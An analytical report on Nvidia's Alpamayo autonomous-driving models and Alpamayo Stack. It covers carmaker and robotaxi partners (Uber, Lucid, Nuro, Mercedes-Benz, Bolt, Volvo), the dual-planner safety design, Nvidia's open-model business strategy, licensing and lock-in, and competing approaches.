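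California regulates passenger service separately. In *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California*, S&P Global reported that Nuro had also obtained a "Drivered Pilot Permit" from the state's Public Utilities Commission. As its name suggests, this permit is for a pilot service with a driver in the car, so it would not by itself allow the driverless service planned for 2027.

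In April, Electrek (2026) reported that Uber had committed to up to 20,000 Gravity robotaxis. The later report on the permit put the planned fleet at 35,000 or more. Kothari counts just over 100 test cars on the road, in the San Francisco area and Houston. The larger planned fleet reflects Uber's hopes for expansion and isn't evidence that the cars are ready.

Nuro's software drives these cars. Lucid describes it as an end-to-end AI model that Nuro developed and combined with "clear, verifiable safety logic". Nvidia supplies the computer, which uses DRIVE AGX Thor. Lucid doesn't mention Alpamayo in the January announcement, and Nvidia's fact page lists Nuro only as a partner for its vehicle platforms. Nuro could in principle use an Alpamayo teacher to label recordings or evaluate its own model, but the companies have announced nothing to suggest that it does.

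Lucid, Nuro and Uber unveiled the robotaxi in Las Vegas on 5 January, the day Nvidia released Alpamayo, and displayed it in Nvidia's exhibition. A visitor who saw a Lucid robotaxi with an Nvidia computer and read that Lucid and Uber supported Alpamayo could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Alpamayo was driving it.

### Uber

Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's autonomous vehicle work and its delivery business, also made two statements that day. In Nvidia's press release, Maredia said that Alpamayo created "exciting new opportunities for the industry" and could increase safe Level 4 deployments. In the robotaxi press release, Maredia said Uber was proud to bring the Lucid and Nuro vehicle to market later that year. Uber had a vehicle, a software supplier and a launch date for the Nuro project, but offered only general praise for Alpamayo. Uber has since missed that date, but the difference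 is still a good indication that the Nuro project was further along.

Uber has the clearest record of working with the open models, since researchers at its AV Labs ran the text-swapping experiments on Alpamayo. This barely puts Uber at the development level, because the researchers were evaluating Nvidia's models, not building a driving system from them. Licensing restrictions also kept them from testing on data like Alpamayo's own, and Uber's agreements with Nvidia apparently hadn't lifted those restrictions.

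Nvidia also lists Uber among the companies that use Cosmos Reason, the general model behind Alpamayo 1's backbone, for AI agents in traffic and workplace productivity, not as a driving model.

Uber made its largest commitment to Nvidia on 16 March 2026, when the two companies announced a plan for robotaxis that run entirely on DRIVE AV, in 28 cities on four continents by 2028. (Nvidia's summary has "28 markets".) The first vehicles are due in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027. Nvidia described this as an expanded partnership, so the companies already had some kind of agreement. Uber's robotaxis will probably run a version of what Nvidia now calls the Alpamayo Stack.

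In the same announcement, Nvidia said that the fleet "will tap into NVIDIA Alpamayo open models" to speed up development and deployment. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a programme for the open models, but the phrase is too vague to count as one. It could mean that a small model distilled from Alpamayo will help drive the cars, or that engineers will use the large models to label recordings and find difficult scenes. In either case, Nvidia would probably do most of the work, because it supplies the driving software, and Uber would buy the result.

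Nvidia's August fact page doesn't clear this up. It cites only the January announcement for Uber's connection with Alpamayo and leaves out the March plan. It also lists Lucid and JLR as the only companies that appear both in Alpamayo material and among Nvidia's partners for vehicle computers and Hyperion. That is hard to reconcile with the March announcement, in which Nvidia said Uber was building its network on Hyperion and would draw on the Alpamayo models. The list may cover only companies that make vehicles or driving software, or Nvidia may not have updated it.

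Nvidia didn't mention driving data from Uber in the March announcement. Data from Uber's ordinary trips would probably be of limited use for training a model like Alpamayo, which needs synchronised video from several cameras and an accurate record of the car's motion. Few Uber drivers' cars can record both. Uber could collect suitable data with specially equipped cars or from its robotaxis, and it might also know where rare situations happen most often, because its trips cover so many streets.

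The plan is also less detailed than the one with Lucid and Nuro. Nvidia did not name a carmaker or give a number of vehicles, and said only that a growing range of carmakers' platforms would support the service. Without a named vehicle, it is hard to judge how close the fleet is to production.

The schedule is demanding. If the Nuro project launches publicly in the first quarter of 2027, it will have taken between 13 and 16 months from its first autonomous road tests. With similar preparation, Uber's Nvidia-driven cars would have needed to start supervised tests between about March and May 2026 to launch at the end of June 2027. Nvidia could go faster if results from testing its software in other cars apply to these. It could also meet the date with a supervisor on board, since the announcement doesn't promise driverless rides from the first day.

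Uber and Nvidia would have to open in 26 more places in 18 months, or about three every two months, to go from two areas in mid-2027 to 28 cities by the end of 2028. Each new country would have its own approval process and traffic rules, and the software might need further training for local roads. Some of the 28 cities seem likely to open late or begin with only a few cars.

If both schedules hold, robotaxis with Nuro's software and robotaxis with Nvidia's will start carrying Uber's customers in the Bay Area within a few months of each other. Uber could then compare them on the same streets and send more rides to whichever is safer and cheaper. A carmaker that has designed Nvidia's computer and sensors into a car can't switch suppliers as easily, so Uber's agreement, though large, is probably a weaker commitment to Nvidia's software than Lucid's plan for its midsize cars.

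## The Alpamayo Stack, Nvidia's full driving software, and its customers

The Alpamayo Stack is Nvidia's software for driving a car, from emergency braking to whole trips across a city. JLR, Lucid and Uber have made plans to use its predecessor, DRIVE AV, but Mercedes-Benz was the first to put Nvidia's full software into a production car, the CLA, which operates at Level 2. Bolt and Volvo Cars chose the Stack in October 2026 for future vehicles.

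### Two driving systems and an evaluator

The Stack contains two systems that can each plan the car's path. One is an end-to-end neural network, which includes Nvidia's reasoning model. The other is a conventional system with separate perception and planning programs. Nvidia described the conventional system as safety-certified and the end-to-end one as designed for complex situations on its DRIVE AV product page. The two run in parallel, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*.

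Another component lets the end-to-end system drive when that system's plan looks safe, and otherwise hands control to the conventional one. Jensen Huang called it a policy and safety evaluator at CES in January, as Constellation Research reports in *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published the evaluator's criteria.

When a road worker waves traffic through a red light, the end-to-end system may plan to go, while the conventional system will probably plan to stop. If the evaluator accepts the end-to-end plan, the car crosses the junction. Otherwise it waits at the light, which is probably safe but holds up everyone behind it.

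How much safety this arrangement adds depends on more than the evaluator. Let $p$ be the share of situations in which the end-to-end plan is unsafe, $c$ the share of those that the evaluator catches, and $q$ the chance that the conventional system also fails after a handover. Ignoring unnecessary handovers, the share of situations that end badly is:

$$U=p\,\bigl[(1-c)+c\,q\bigr]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the end-to-end plan is unsafe in one of every 1,000 situations and the evaluator catches 95% of those cases. If the conventional system fails in a tenth of the handovers, about one situation in 6,900 ends badly. If it fails in half of them, about one in 1,900 does. The less favourable case is quite plausible, because a scene that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. A conventional planner with an excellent record on ordinary roads could still do badly in the scenes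 it receives from the evaluator.

Ali Kani, Nvidia's vice president of automotive, has used "Alpamayo" for the end-to-end half and "Halos" for the conventional half, according to Turing Post. But Nvidia normally uses "Halos" for its whole safety system, including tools that never enter a car. When a carmaker says it has adopted Halos, its cars therefore may or may not contain the conventional driving software.

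The product also includes many functions that need no written reasoning. On the DRIVE AV page, Nvidia listed emergency braking, evasive steering, monitoring for drowsy drivers, several kinds of automated parking, and help with towing a trailer. The product name covered everything from Level 2++ to Level 4, so a carmaker can be a customer for the Stack while selling only a driver-assistance system.

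### From DRIVE AV to the Alpamayo Stack

Nvidia adopted the name Alpamayo Stack between August and mid-October 2026. In March it still used "DRIVE AV" for the software in its robotaxi plan with Uber, and in August its fact page still listed NVIDIA DRIVE as the brand for the full system. By 16 October, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz were announcing work with the Alpamayo Stack.

The history of the DRIVE AV page suggests that Nvidia renamed an existing product after gradually adding to it. In the opening of an older version, Nvidia described perception, prediction, planning and control without mentioning Alpamayo. In a later version, it said the Alpamayo vision-language-action model was "deployed on the E2E stack", meaning the end-to-end half. By November, the same web address led to a page about Alpamayo, where Nvidia divided the family into two:

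- **The Alpamayo Open Platform** contains the open models, simulation tools and datasets.
- **The Alpamayo Stack** is the in-car software, which runs on Hyperion and combines a reasoning model with independent safeguards.

This division clears up some of the earlier confusion, though both halves still share a name. Nvidia's August fact page warned writers not to present customers for its vehicle computers, including Mercedes-Benz and Volvo Cars, as Alpamayo partners. That advice is now partly out of date, because about ten weeks later both companies had announced that they would use the Alpamayo Stack. According to 凤凰网, Nvidia also plans to release an Alpamayo Agentic Factory in early 2027, which will use AI agents to connect data preparation, training and simulation.

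Nvidia has not presented the Stack as open. The licences on its fact page cover the downloadable weights, the published code and the datasets, and on the November page Nvidia calls only the Platform "open". Nvidia invites companies that want to go into production to request a consultation.

The difference makes Nvidia's safety claims harder for outsiders to check. Outside researchers could swap the text in Alpamayo 1.5 and measure the effect on its path because they had the weights. They can't repeat this on the Stack's model unless Nvidia or a carmaker gives them access, and results from the open models may not carry over. They also can't measure how often the evaluator makes the wrong choice, which could matter more to the car's safety than the quality of the model's explanations.

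### Mercedes-Benz and the CLA

Mercedes-Benz sells the CLA's city driving feature as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. The driver sets a destination and presses a button, and the car helps with steering, speed and navigation through city traffic. Ola Källenius, the company's chief executive, rode in a test car from San Francisco into Silicon Valley and called it "a very sophisticated level two system", as Constellation Research reports. Nvidia calls it "Level 2++".

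In January, Huang said the launch would come in the first quarter of 2026 in the United States, the second quarter in Europe and later in the year in Asia, according to Electrek. Nvidia was less precise on its DRIVE AV page, promising an American launch "later this year". In October, Jörg Burzer, Mercedes-Benz's chief technology officer, described the city system as something the two companies had already built, and called it Mercedes-Benz's first "for the western world". That wording suggests that Mercedes-Benz uses a different system elsewhere, presumably in China.

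On 21 October, nearly four months after the end of the quarter Huang had given for Europe, 凤凰网 reported that Mercedes-Benz expected German approval for city point-to-point driving soon. The delay affected only this feature. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval to offer a Level 2 system, while in Europe an authority has to approve such a feature first. The slower start in Germany is therefore not a sign that the software performs worse there.

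On its partner page, *Mercedes Benz*, Nvidia also notes that Euro NCAP, the European safety-testing organisation, named the CLA the best performer of 2025. This is good evidence for the car's crash protection and ordinary safety systems. Euro NCAP doesn't test whether a car can complete a trip through a city, so the result isn't evidence about city driving.

### Whether the CLA runs an Alpamayo model

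Electrek reported from CES that the CLA would be the first production vehicle with Nvidia's full driving software, including the new Alpamayo reasoning. Soares described the S-Class similarly later that month, saying that Alpamayo was at the core and that its AI was refined and engineered for production inside DRIVE AV. If the same was true of the CLA, customers would already be driving with software derived from the models that researchers can download.

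Nvidia's August fact page suggests that the Mercedes-Benz CLAs on the road by then did not contain a distilled Alpamayo model. The company expected the first production vehicles with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. It also left Mercedes-Benz off the list of companies connected with Alpamayo.

The most likely explanation is that the CLA launched with an end-to-end network that was not a distilled Alpamayo model, and that Nvidia intends to add a distilled model through a software update. Nordqvist (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*, notes that MB.OS, the carmaker's operating system, supports remote updates to driving functions. The January statements are consistent with this explanation if "Alpamayo" had its broader meaning at the time.

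*Future Volvos Will Have Door To Door Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) calls the CLA the first car to launch with the Alpamayo Stack. That is reasonable if the Stack is DRIVE AV under a new name, but it doesn't establish which neural network the car contains. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the CLA was the first production car with Nvidia's full driving software.

### The agreement of 16 October 2026

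Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership to develop more advanced driver assistance and, later, Level 4 vehicles. The division of work is fairly clear from *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026): MB.OS handles new driving functions and updates, Hyperion provides the computers and sensors, and the Alpamayo Stack does the driving. Halos adds a safety system parallel to Mercedes-Benz's existing one.

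The companies named no car models and gave no launch date. As Nordqvist points out, they also disclosed no financial terms, published no independent safety results and reported no regulatory approval for a driverless system. They said they were aiming for "safe highly automated driving in the next decade", which could mean within ten years or in the 2030s. The extension is strong evidence that Mercedes-Benz is satisfied enough to continue with Nvidia, but it gives little indication of when driverless Mercedes cars will carry passengers.

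The idea of "robolimousines" predated the announcement. In January, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia had presented plans for S-Class robotaxis that passengers would book through Uber. Transport Topics' *Nvidia and Mercedes Advance Robotaxi Partnership* reported that those plans had no timeline either, and that Mercedes-Benz was also pursuing other collaborations on automated driving.

Mercedes-Benz's plans for Level 3 are less clear. The company used to offer a Level 3 system on the S-Class and EQS for motorway speeds of up to 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour. It dropped the system in Europe earlier in 2026 because of high development costs, which Anderson (2026), in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*, attributes partly to an expensive lidar. Anderson concludes that the company now means to go straight from Level 2++ to Level 4. But 凤凰网 and Potter report that the extended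 partnership also covers Level 3, so Mercedes-Benz may only be looking for a cheaper way to offer it.

### Bolt's robotaxis

Bolt and Lucid announced their plan for at least 25,000 automated vehicles in Europe on 17 September 2026. They had chosen Hyperion for the computers and sensors but had not said who would supply the driving software. Five weeks later, Bolt named the Alpamayo Stack as the driving software.

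The first step is data collection in Madrid in 2027, which still needs regulatory approval. Lambert reports that the cars won't carry riders at the start. They will record driving data that Bolt and Nvidia can use to adapt and test the software. The two companies will also connect the software to Bolt's fleet management system.

Lambert names Germany and France as the next important markets, while 凤凰网 and Potter mention only Germany. Bolt hasn't said which Lucid model will go to Madrid. The September agreement was based on Lucid's midsize cars. The first of these is delayed until 2027, so Lucid may have few of them available when data collection begins.

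Opening a public service before the second half of 2028 would be fast for Bolt. If it began autonomous tests in Madrid in mid-2027 and took the same 13 to 16 months to open as Nuro's service for Uber, it would start carrying riders between about August and October 2028. Collecting data first would delay the opening, but experience from Nvidia's planned robotaxis in California could bring it forward.

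Bolt is nevertheless an important customer for the Stack because it wants the software to replace drivers, not just assist them. It also plans to use the software in vehicles from several manufacturers, starting with Lucid. If that succeeds, it will show that Nvidia's software can work in vehicles with different shapes, brakes and steering. For now, the 25,000 vehicles are a target and can't be counted as cars using the software.

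### Volvo Cars

Volvo Cars announced in October that it would use Hyperion, the Halos operating system and the Alpamayo Stack in future cars. The first will be a next-generation model, which the company has not named, according to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026). Volvo wants the software to handle motorways, city traffic and parking.

Volvo plans to gradually introduce "eyes-off" driving (Level 3) and then "mind-off" driving (presumably Level 4). Anderson reports that Alwin Bakkenes, who heads Volvo's software development, said mind-off driving would arrive within the decade. Volvo would thus start with the kind of system that Mercedes-Benz and BMW recently stopped working on, partly because they thought customers had little interest in it.

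Volvo already uses Nvidia's computers in its EX90, but the driving software is changing. Until now, those computers ran programs that Volvo wrote itself or got from Zenseact, its wholly owned software company, according to Nvidia's page about the partnership. Replacing even part of that software is a bigger step than buying another generation of chips, because Volvo has to rely on Nvidia for how its cars behave.

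Zenseact has about 580 employees, some 550 of them in Gothenburg. Their union representative, Sven Eriksson, said the agreement was causing some worry among members, according to Evertiq's *Zenseact söker externa kunder efter Volvos Nvidia-samarbete* (2026). Zenseact says it will keep supplying Volvo with driver assistance and active safety but will also look for outside partners and business. It is still unclear how much its work will overlap with Nvidia's, but the overlap could be large because the Stack also includes driver assistance and active safety.

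### Hyperion with other driving software

Several other companies build on Hyperion but have not chosen the Stack. The table compares their plans with those of the Stack's customers, except JLR, Lucid and Uber.

| Company | Vehicle | Driving software | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | CLA | Alpamayo Stack, launched as DRIVE AV | In production at Level 2 |
| Bolt | Lucid robotaxis | Alpamayo Stack | Data collection planned for 2027 |
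| Volvo Cars | Unnamed new model | Alpamayo Stack | Announced |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | ID. Buzz AD van | Open to different systems | Platform on show |
| Einride | Freight trucks | Einride Driver | In development |

Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles showed its van in Berlin at the same event where Bolt presented its choice. According to 凤凰网, Volkswagen uses Hyperion so that the van can support different driving systems. Fleet operators could then choose their own software without Volkswagen having to redesign the computers and sensors each time. Nvidia would sell hardware whichever software they chose, but the van alone isn't evidence of demand for the Stack.

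The Volkswagen Group also uses Nvidia's development tools. Porsche is leading work across the group's brands to turn recordings from their cars into datasets and simulated scenes. Nvidia, which supplies the tools, estimates that this could remove up to 90% of repeated road tests and shorten development by up to 85%. Those figures concern preparation and testing, and the group could buy many such tools without selling a car that Nvidia's software drives.

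Potter reports that Einride, which develops self-driving freight trucks, writes its own driving software but combines Hyperion with Halos, Alpamayo and Nvidia's Cosmos models for training and validation. This seems to match the use Nvidia originally proposed for the open models, which was helping engineers develop a separate driving system. Einride may use the open models more directly than Mercedes-Benz or Volvo Cars does, though it hasn't explained which Alpamayo model it uses or how.

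The name "Volvo" can also mislead, because Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo Group are separate companies. In October 2025, Waabi (2025) announced that it had put its own driving software into the Volvo VNL Autonomous, a truck that uses Hyperion and DRIVE AGX Thor. Its partner was Volvo Group's Volvo Autonomous Solutions. A report of "Volvo" trucks on Nvidia hardware therefore doesn't describe a customer for the Alpamayo Stack.

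### Production cars with a distilled model

In their October announcements, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars and Bolt named no production vehicle that uses a model distilled from Alpamayo. Nvidia expects one in late 2026 or early 2027, which leaves several months for it to appear. Potter wrote on 23 October that none of the European projects on show was yet a full commercial service and that most still needed approval.

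The CLA is the most likely first example, since it is already in production and can receive new driving software remotely. A car built around Alpamayo 2 Edge will probably take longer, because Nvidia announced that model only in October and most of a carmaker's work begins after downloading it. Nvidia may have had an internal version earlier, which would give its own Stack a head start over companies that work from the download.

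To prove that a car runs a model distilled from Alpamayo, Nvidia or a carmaker would have to name the car, its software version and the Alpamayo model used. Calling a car "powered by Alpamayo" isn't enough, because the phrase could refer to the whole Stack. The first car with a distilled model could also arrive unannounced, since the open licence doesn't require a company to disclose what it trained that model on.

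A carmaker that sold cars with a fine-tuned copy of Alpamayo 2 Edge would probably leave more evidence of using it. If the model is licensed under OpenMDW-1.1, like the rest of the family, the company would have to pass on the licence and any notices, which carmakers often include in a car's menus or manual. A model that Nvidia supplied inside the Stack could have different terms, and buyers might find no licence text for it in either place.

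## Why Nvidia opens the models and what it does to competition

Nvidia charges nothing for the Alpamayo models, even when a carmaker distills one into its own software. Nvidia can still profit because training, testing and running such software takes a lot of computing, and it mainly sells computers.

### Free models and paid computers

Driving software and the computers that run it are complements, meaning products that people use together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other usually rises. If a carmaker can spend $3,000 per car on automated driving and the software costs $2,000, it has at most $1,000 left for the computer. If the software is free, the carmaker can buy a better computer or install the system in cheaper cars, and either choice benefits a company that sells the computers.

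In The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI*, Bill Wong, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said that Nvidia's open models in general leave its customers with "more money for hardware" by removing the cost of software. *Nvidia Releases Open-Source Software for Self-Driving Cars*, a news report on the first Alpamayo model, made a similar argument about cars, that faster development should mean more demand for Nvidia's chips.

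Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said much the same in July 2026. Investors had sold Nvidia shares after the release of Kimi, a cheap and capable Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights. They feared that efficient models would reduce the need for chips. Huang told Axios, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), that the opposite was true and that "free AI should be great for hardware".

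The argument is probably weaker for driving than for AI in general. If each project needs a tenth of the computing, Nvidia needs ten times as many projects to sell as much, and there are only a few dozen large carmakers. KE:SAI's success with a small network suggests that some projects could need much less computing. But developers often use the savings to run larger experiments, and Nvidia's approach uses a lot of computing for large teacher models and simulation.

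Nvidia also has a defensive reason to open its models. The Daily Upside points out that money spent on closed models helps OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for chips of their own. Nvidia faces a similar problem in self-driving, because Tesla designs the computers in its cars and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google designs AI chips. If those two companies supplied most of the world's self-driving cars, Nvidia would have few buyers for DRIVE AGX Thor, so it benefits from helping other carmakers compete.

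A developer who starts with a free model can end up paying Nvidia at several stages:

| Stage | What Nvidia can sell | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling, fine-tuning and distillation | Data-centre GPUs, bought or rented | Other companies' chips, with some extra engineering |
| Simulation | GPUs | Other simulators; AlpaSim's code is open, but its scenes depend on Nvidia's NuRec |
| Running the model in a car | DRIVE AGX Thor and the Hyperion design | Other in-vehicle computers, without Nvidia's help |
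| A complete driving system | The Alpamayo Stack | Wayve, Mobileye, Qualcomm, Momenta and others |

TechInsights' *One-Two Punch of NVIDIA's Alpamayo and Rubin Could Accelerate AV Deployment* (2026) links the first of these stages to the January announcement, where Nvidia presented Alpamayo alongside Rubin, its new generation of data-centre computers. TechInsights also asks whether faster training in the cloud gets cars into production sooner. It may not if validation takes most of the time, but Nvidia would already have sold the training computers.

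### What Nvidia earns from cars

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Since spring 2026, Nvidia has stopped publishing a separate figure for cars and has reported automotive revenue under "Edge Computing", together with PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network equipment and robots. That group brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

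Nvidia (2026) last reported automotive revenue separately for the quarter that ended in January 2026. It was $604 million, less than 1% of the company's total, and $2.3 billion for the full financial year. Based on Nvidia's restated figures, automotive sales made up about a tenth of Edge Computing revenue in that quarter. If that share hasn't changed, they brought in roughly $850 million in the latest quarter. This estimate is rough because sales of PCs and workstation chips could have grown faster or slower than sales to carmakers.

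Nvidia's automotive revenue also leaves out much of what it earns from self-driving, because the company counts the computers that train driving models as data-centre equipment. Tesla, the clearest example, doesn't use Nvidia's chips to drive its cars, but the headline of Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Calls Out Automakers For Doing 'Very Little'* puts its spending on Nvidia hardware for AI training at $10 billion. That is more than four times Nvidia's automotive revenue for the last financial year, although Tesla probably spread the spending over several years.

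The Next Web sees the business motive mainly in the car, where Nvidia "gives the model away and sells the silicon". That is true, but car chips would be a small business for Nvidia even if they sold extremely well. If Nvidia sold a $1,000 computer for every one of the roughly 90 million vehicles built worldwide each year, it would earn $90 billion a year, less than its data-centre business earned in the latest quarter. The in-vehicle computer may matter more as a way to keep carmakers using Nvidia's tools throughout development.

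The models don't have to increase sales by much to pay for themselves. Nvidia hasn't published what Alpamayo costs, but if it costs $500 million a year, Nvidia would need about $670 million in additional sales to cover it at a gross margin of 75%. That is 0.15% of a year's data-centre revenue at the current rate. An increase that small wouldn't be visible in Nvidia's accounts, so the accounts can't be used to judge whether the strategy works.

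### Whether a carmaker can leave

The model's licence, OpenMDW-1.1, allows a company to run the weights on any hardware, and any sufficiently capable chip can process them. The licence therefore doesn't create the lock-in that Nvidia is accused of, in which carmakers start with a free model and find that they can only put it on the road with Nvidia's chip. Only the public driving recordings carry a condition about "using NVIDIA technology".

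The pressure to use Nvidia's hardware comes from its tools. Nvidia documents one way to deploy Alpamayo in a vehicle, which is to compile it with TensorRT and run it on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor computer. A compiled TensorRT program runs only on Nvidia's chips, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own four-bit number format. The safety documents that come with DriveOS and Halos also apply to Nvidia's platform.

To use a Qualcomm chip, a carmaker could start from the original weights or from the exchange format ONNX, which Nvidia's process for Alpamayo 2 Edge already includes. Its engineers would compile the model with Qualcomm's tools, replace any operations the chip doesn't support, and quantise the model again. The hardest part would probably be linking the backbone to the action expert, because the expert needs the backbone's stored results from every layer and the two have to share memory efficiently.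 The engineers would then have to repeat the safety tests.

This work is worth doing if the carmaker sells enough cars. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of moving, $c_N$ the price of Nvidia's computer, $c_R$ the price of the rival's and $n$ the number of cars. Moving pays off when:

$$n\,(c_N-c_R)>F$$

If the move costs $50 million and saves $200 per car, the carmaker has to sell more than 250,000 cars to benefit. A large manufacturer can sell that many in a few months. Lucid delivered fewer than 20,000 cars in 2025, so it would need more than a decade at that rate. The lock-in is therefore much stronger for small carmakers, which also have the most to gain from a free model.

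Nobody appears to have published an example of an Alpamayo model driving a car on a non-Nvidia chip. This isn't strong evidence of lock-in, because no carmaker has confirmed a production car with a distilled Alpamayo model on Nvidia's chip either, and 2 Edge has been available only since October. A small student model that learned only from Alpamayo's outputs would be easier to move to another chip, because its developer could choose any design, including one made for that chip.

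Nvidia replies that openness lets companies keep control of their data and infrastructure and "own the value they create" in specialised models. The licence supports this. A carmaker doesn't have to send Nvidia its recordings, and it can keep its fine-tuned weights if the two companies fall out. But this doesn't answer the complaint about the cost of switching, because a company can own a model outright and still find it too expensive to move.

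The alternatives can make a carmaker more dependent on its supplier. Mobileye normally sells its driving software together with its own chip, and a customer that leaves can't take the software with it. Customers of the Alpamayo Stack probably can't either, since Nvidia hasn't released the stack's weights. A carmaker that wants to limit its dependence would do better with the open models, provided it has the engineers to work with them.

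Nvidia may soon also own Hugging Face, the site where most developers get the models. In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced an agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, continue to support other companies' chips, and not require Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia keeps that promise, the purchase changes little for a carmaker that has already downloaded the weights. But the site also hosts models that compete with Alpamayo, so Nvidia could influence which ones developers see first.

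### The alternatives open to a carmaker

A carmaker can also develop its own system, work with a robotaxi company, buy finished software or start from another open model. These options differ in who controls the driving data and how much evidence from public roads exists for each.

| Option | What is open | Who holds the driving data | On public roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing alone, as Tesla does | No driving model | Tesla | Level 2 in customers' cars; a robotaxi service since 2025 |
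| Waymo | Datasets and a simulator, for non-commercial research | Waymo | Driverless robotaxis in several American cities |
| Wayve | Research datasets and a benchmark | Wayve and its partners | Test cars; Nissan models planned for the 2027 financial year |
| Mobileye | A published set of safety rules | Mobileye and carmakers | Driver assistance in cars from many makers |
| Qualcomm | No driving model | Qualcomm and carmakers | Driver assistance in BMW's iX3 |
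| Momenta | No driving model | Momenta and carmakers | Driver assistance in many cars sold in China |
| openpilot, from comma.ai | Code and weights | Mainly comma.ai | Level 2 in privately owned cars |
| Apollo, from Baidu | Code for a modular driving system | Baidu | Baidu's own robotaxis, with software beyond the public code |
| Alpamayo | Weights, tools and a small share of the data | Nvidia, plus whatever the carmaker records | No confirmed production car with a distilled model |

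Tesla controls the cars, the in-vehicle computer, the software and the recordings, so it can find a failure in a customer's car, retrain the software and send out an update on its own. Developing this ability took many years and billions of dollars. Few carmakers could copy it, and most would start without a large fleet that can send back video.

Waymo has the most experience with driverless cars. Carmakers that work with it have mainly supplied vehicles for Waymo's own service, which gives them some sales but little control over the software or the relationship with passengers. Toyota and Waymo agreed in 2025 to explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars.

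Wayve, a British company, has the technology closest to Alpamayo. It designs its end-to-end networks to work with different sensors and chips, so its customers may find it easier to change computers than Nvidia's customers would. Its researchers created LingoQA, the test on which Nvidia ranks Alpamayo 2 Super first. Wayve sells access to its production software but doesn't publish the weights. Nvidia has invested in Wayve and supplies computers for its cars, so it can also profit from Wayve's success.

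Mobileye and Qualcomm both sell chips and driving software. Mobileye, an Israeli company, has done so for longer, and it collects map information from its customers' cars. Qualcomm developed its system with BMW and offers it to other carmakers. A carmaker that buys from either company gets a nearly finished product, with much of the testing already done, but it can't examine the network or retrain it freely.

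**Momenta**, a Chinese company, supplies driver assistance to domestic and foreign brands in China, including Mercedes-Benz. A carmaker that sells worldwide may need a supplier like this in addition to Nvidia, because China restricts the export of driving data. The carmaker would have trouble using the same software in the United States, where a rule adopted in January 2025 bars automated driving software from companies linked to China, starting with 2027 model-year cars. The rule applies to Level 3 and above, so Level 2 systems are exempt.

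Among the open alternatives, openpilot is the furthest along in use on public roads. The American company comma.ai publishes the software and sells a small device that drivers fit to their own cars. The device contains a Qualcomm chip, so an open driving model can reach public roads without an Nvidia computer, although openpilot is only a Level 2 system.

China has several kinds of open driving software. Baidu has published Apollo since 2017, but it is closer to the traditional chain of separate programs than to a model like Alpamayo. ORION, from Xiaomi and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Impromptu-VLA, led by Tsinghua University, are downloadable vision-language-action models. Both are useful for research, but neither comes with tools comparable to Nvidia's for getting a model into a car.

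The American rule exempts open-source software, but not if a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. A carmaker that fine-tuned a Chinese open model and kept the weights secret could therefore fall under the ban. This gives Alpamayo a regulatory advantage in the United States.

Alpamayo leaves more of the work to the carmaker than any of the finished products do. No other company on the list offers a model of this size with a permissive licence, a simulator and training tools. But Waymo, Mobileye and Qualcomm already have their software in cars on the road, which may matter more to a carmaker's board than access to the weights.

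### Elon Musk's response and the last rare cases

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to Alpamayo on social media within a day or so of the January announcement. He argued that getting a car to drive well 99% of the time is the easy part and that the hard part is "the long tail of the distribution". In further remarks quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026), he expected several years to pass between a system that "sort of works" and one that is much safer than a human, and several more before established carmakers fitted the necessary cameras and computers at scale. He therefore thought Alpamayo might put pressure on Tesla "in 5 or 6 years, but probably longer".

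Tesla's shares fell 4.1% on 6 January, according to Oninvest's *Musk refused to believe in Tesla and Nvidia competing*, and recovered 1% the next day. This is only weak evidence that investors took Alpamayo seriously, because one day's fall can have many causes.

Huang agreed with Musk that the long tail of rare cases is harder than the first 99%, Stocktwits reports, and called Tesla's system state-of-the-art. Both men had commercial reasons for what they said. Musk was defending Tesla's lead, while Huang was talking about a large customer, and Nvidia had also invested in Musk's AI company, xAI. Still, their agreement on the difficulty is notable because Nvidia had presented Alpamayo as a solution to these rare cases.

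The size of a fleet matters a great deal here. Take an event that happens once every million kilometres. At an average speed of 30 km/h, the number of examples a developer could expect to find is:

| Recordings | Distance | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's public dataset, 1,700 hours | 51,000 km | 0.05 |
| Nvidia's private training data, 115,000 hours | 3.5 million km | 3 or 4 |
| One million customer cars, each driving 12,000 km in a year | 12 billion km | 12,000 |

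The comparison slightly overstates the large fleet's advantage, because customers' cars can't upload everything and the company has to recognise an event to save it. Nvidia also selects its recordings to include rare scenes. But the difference is several thousandfold, so it would still be large after correcting for these factors.

Nvidia responds that a model that can reason needs fewer examples. It said in August that the larger Alpamayo 2 Super generalises better from sparse data. The results so far support this only modestly. On Nvidia's own test of unfamiliar scenes, 2 Super scored only slightly higher than Alpamayo 1.5. Reasoning is also supposed to help with hazards like those that Foutter and colleagues painted into real scenes, but 1.5 rarely responded to them correctly.

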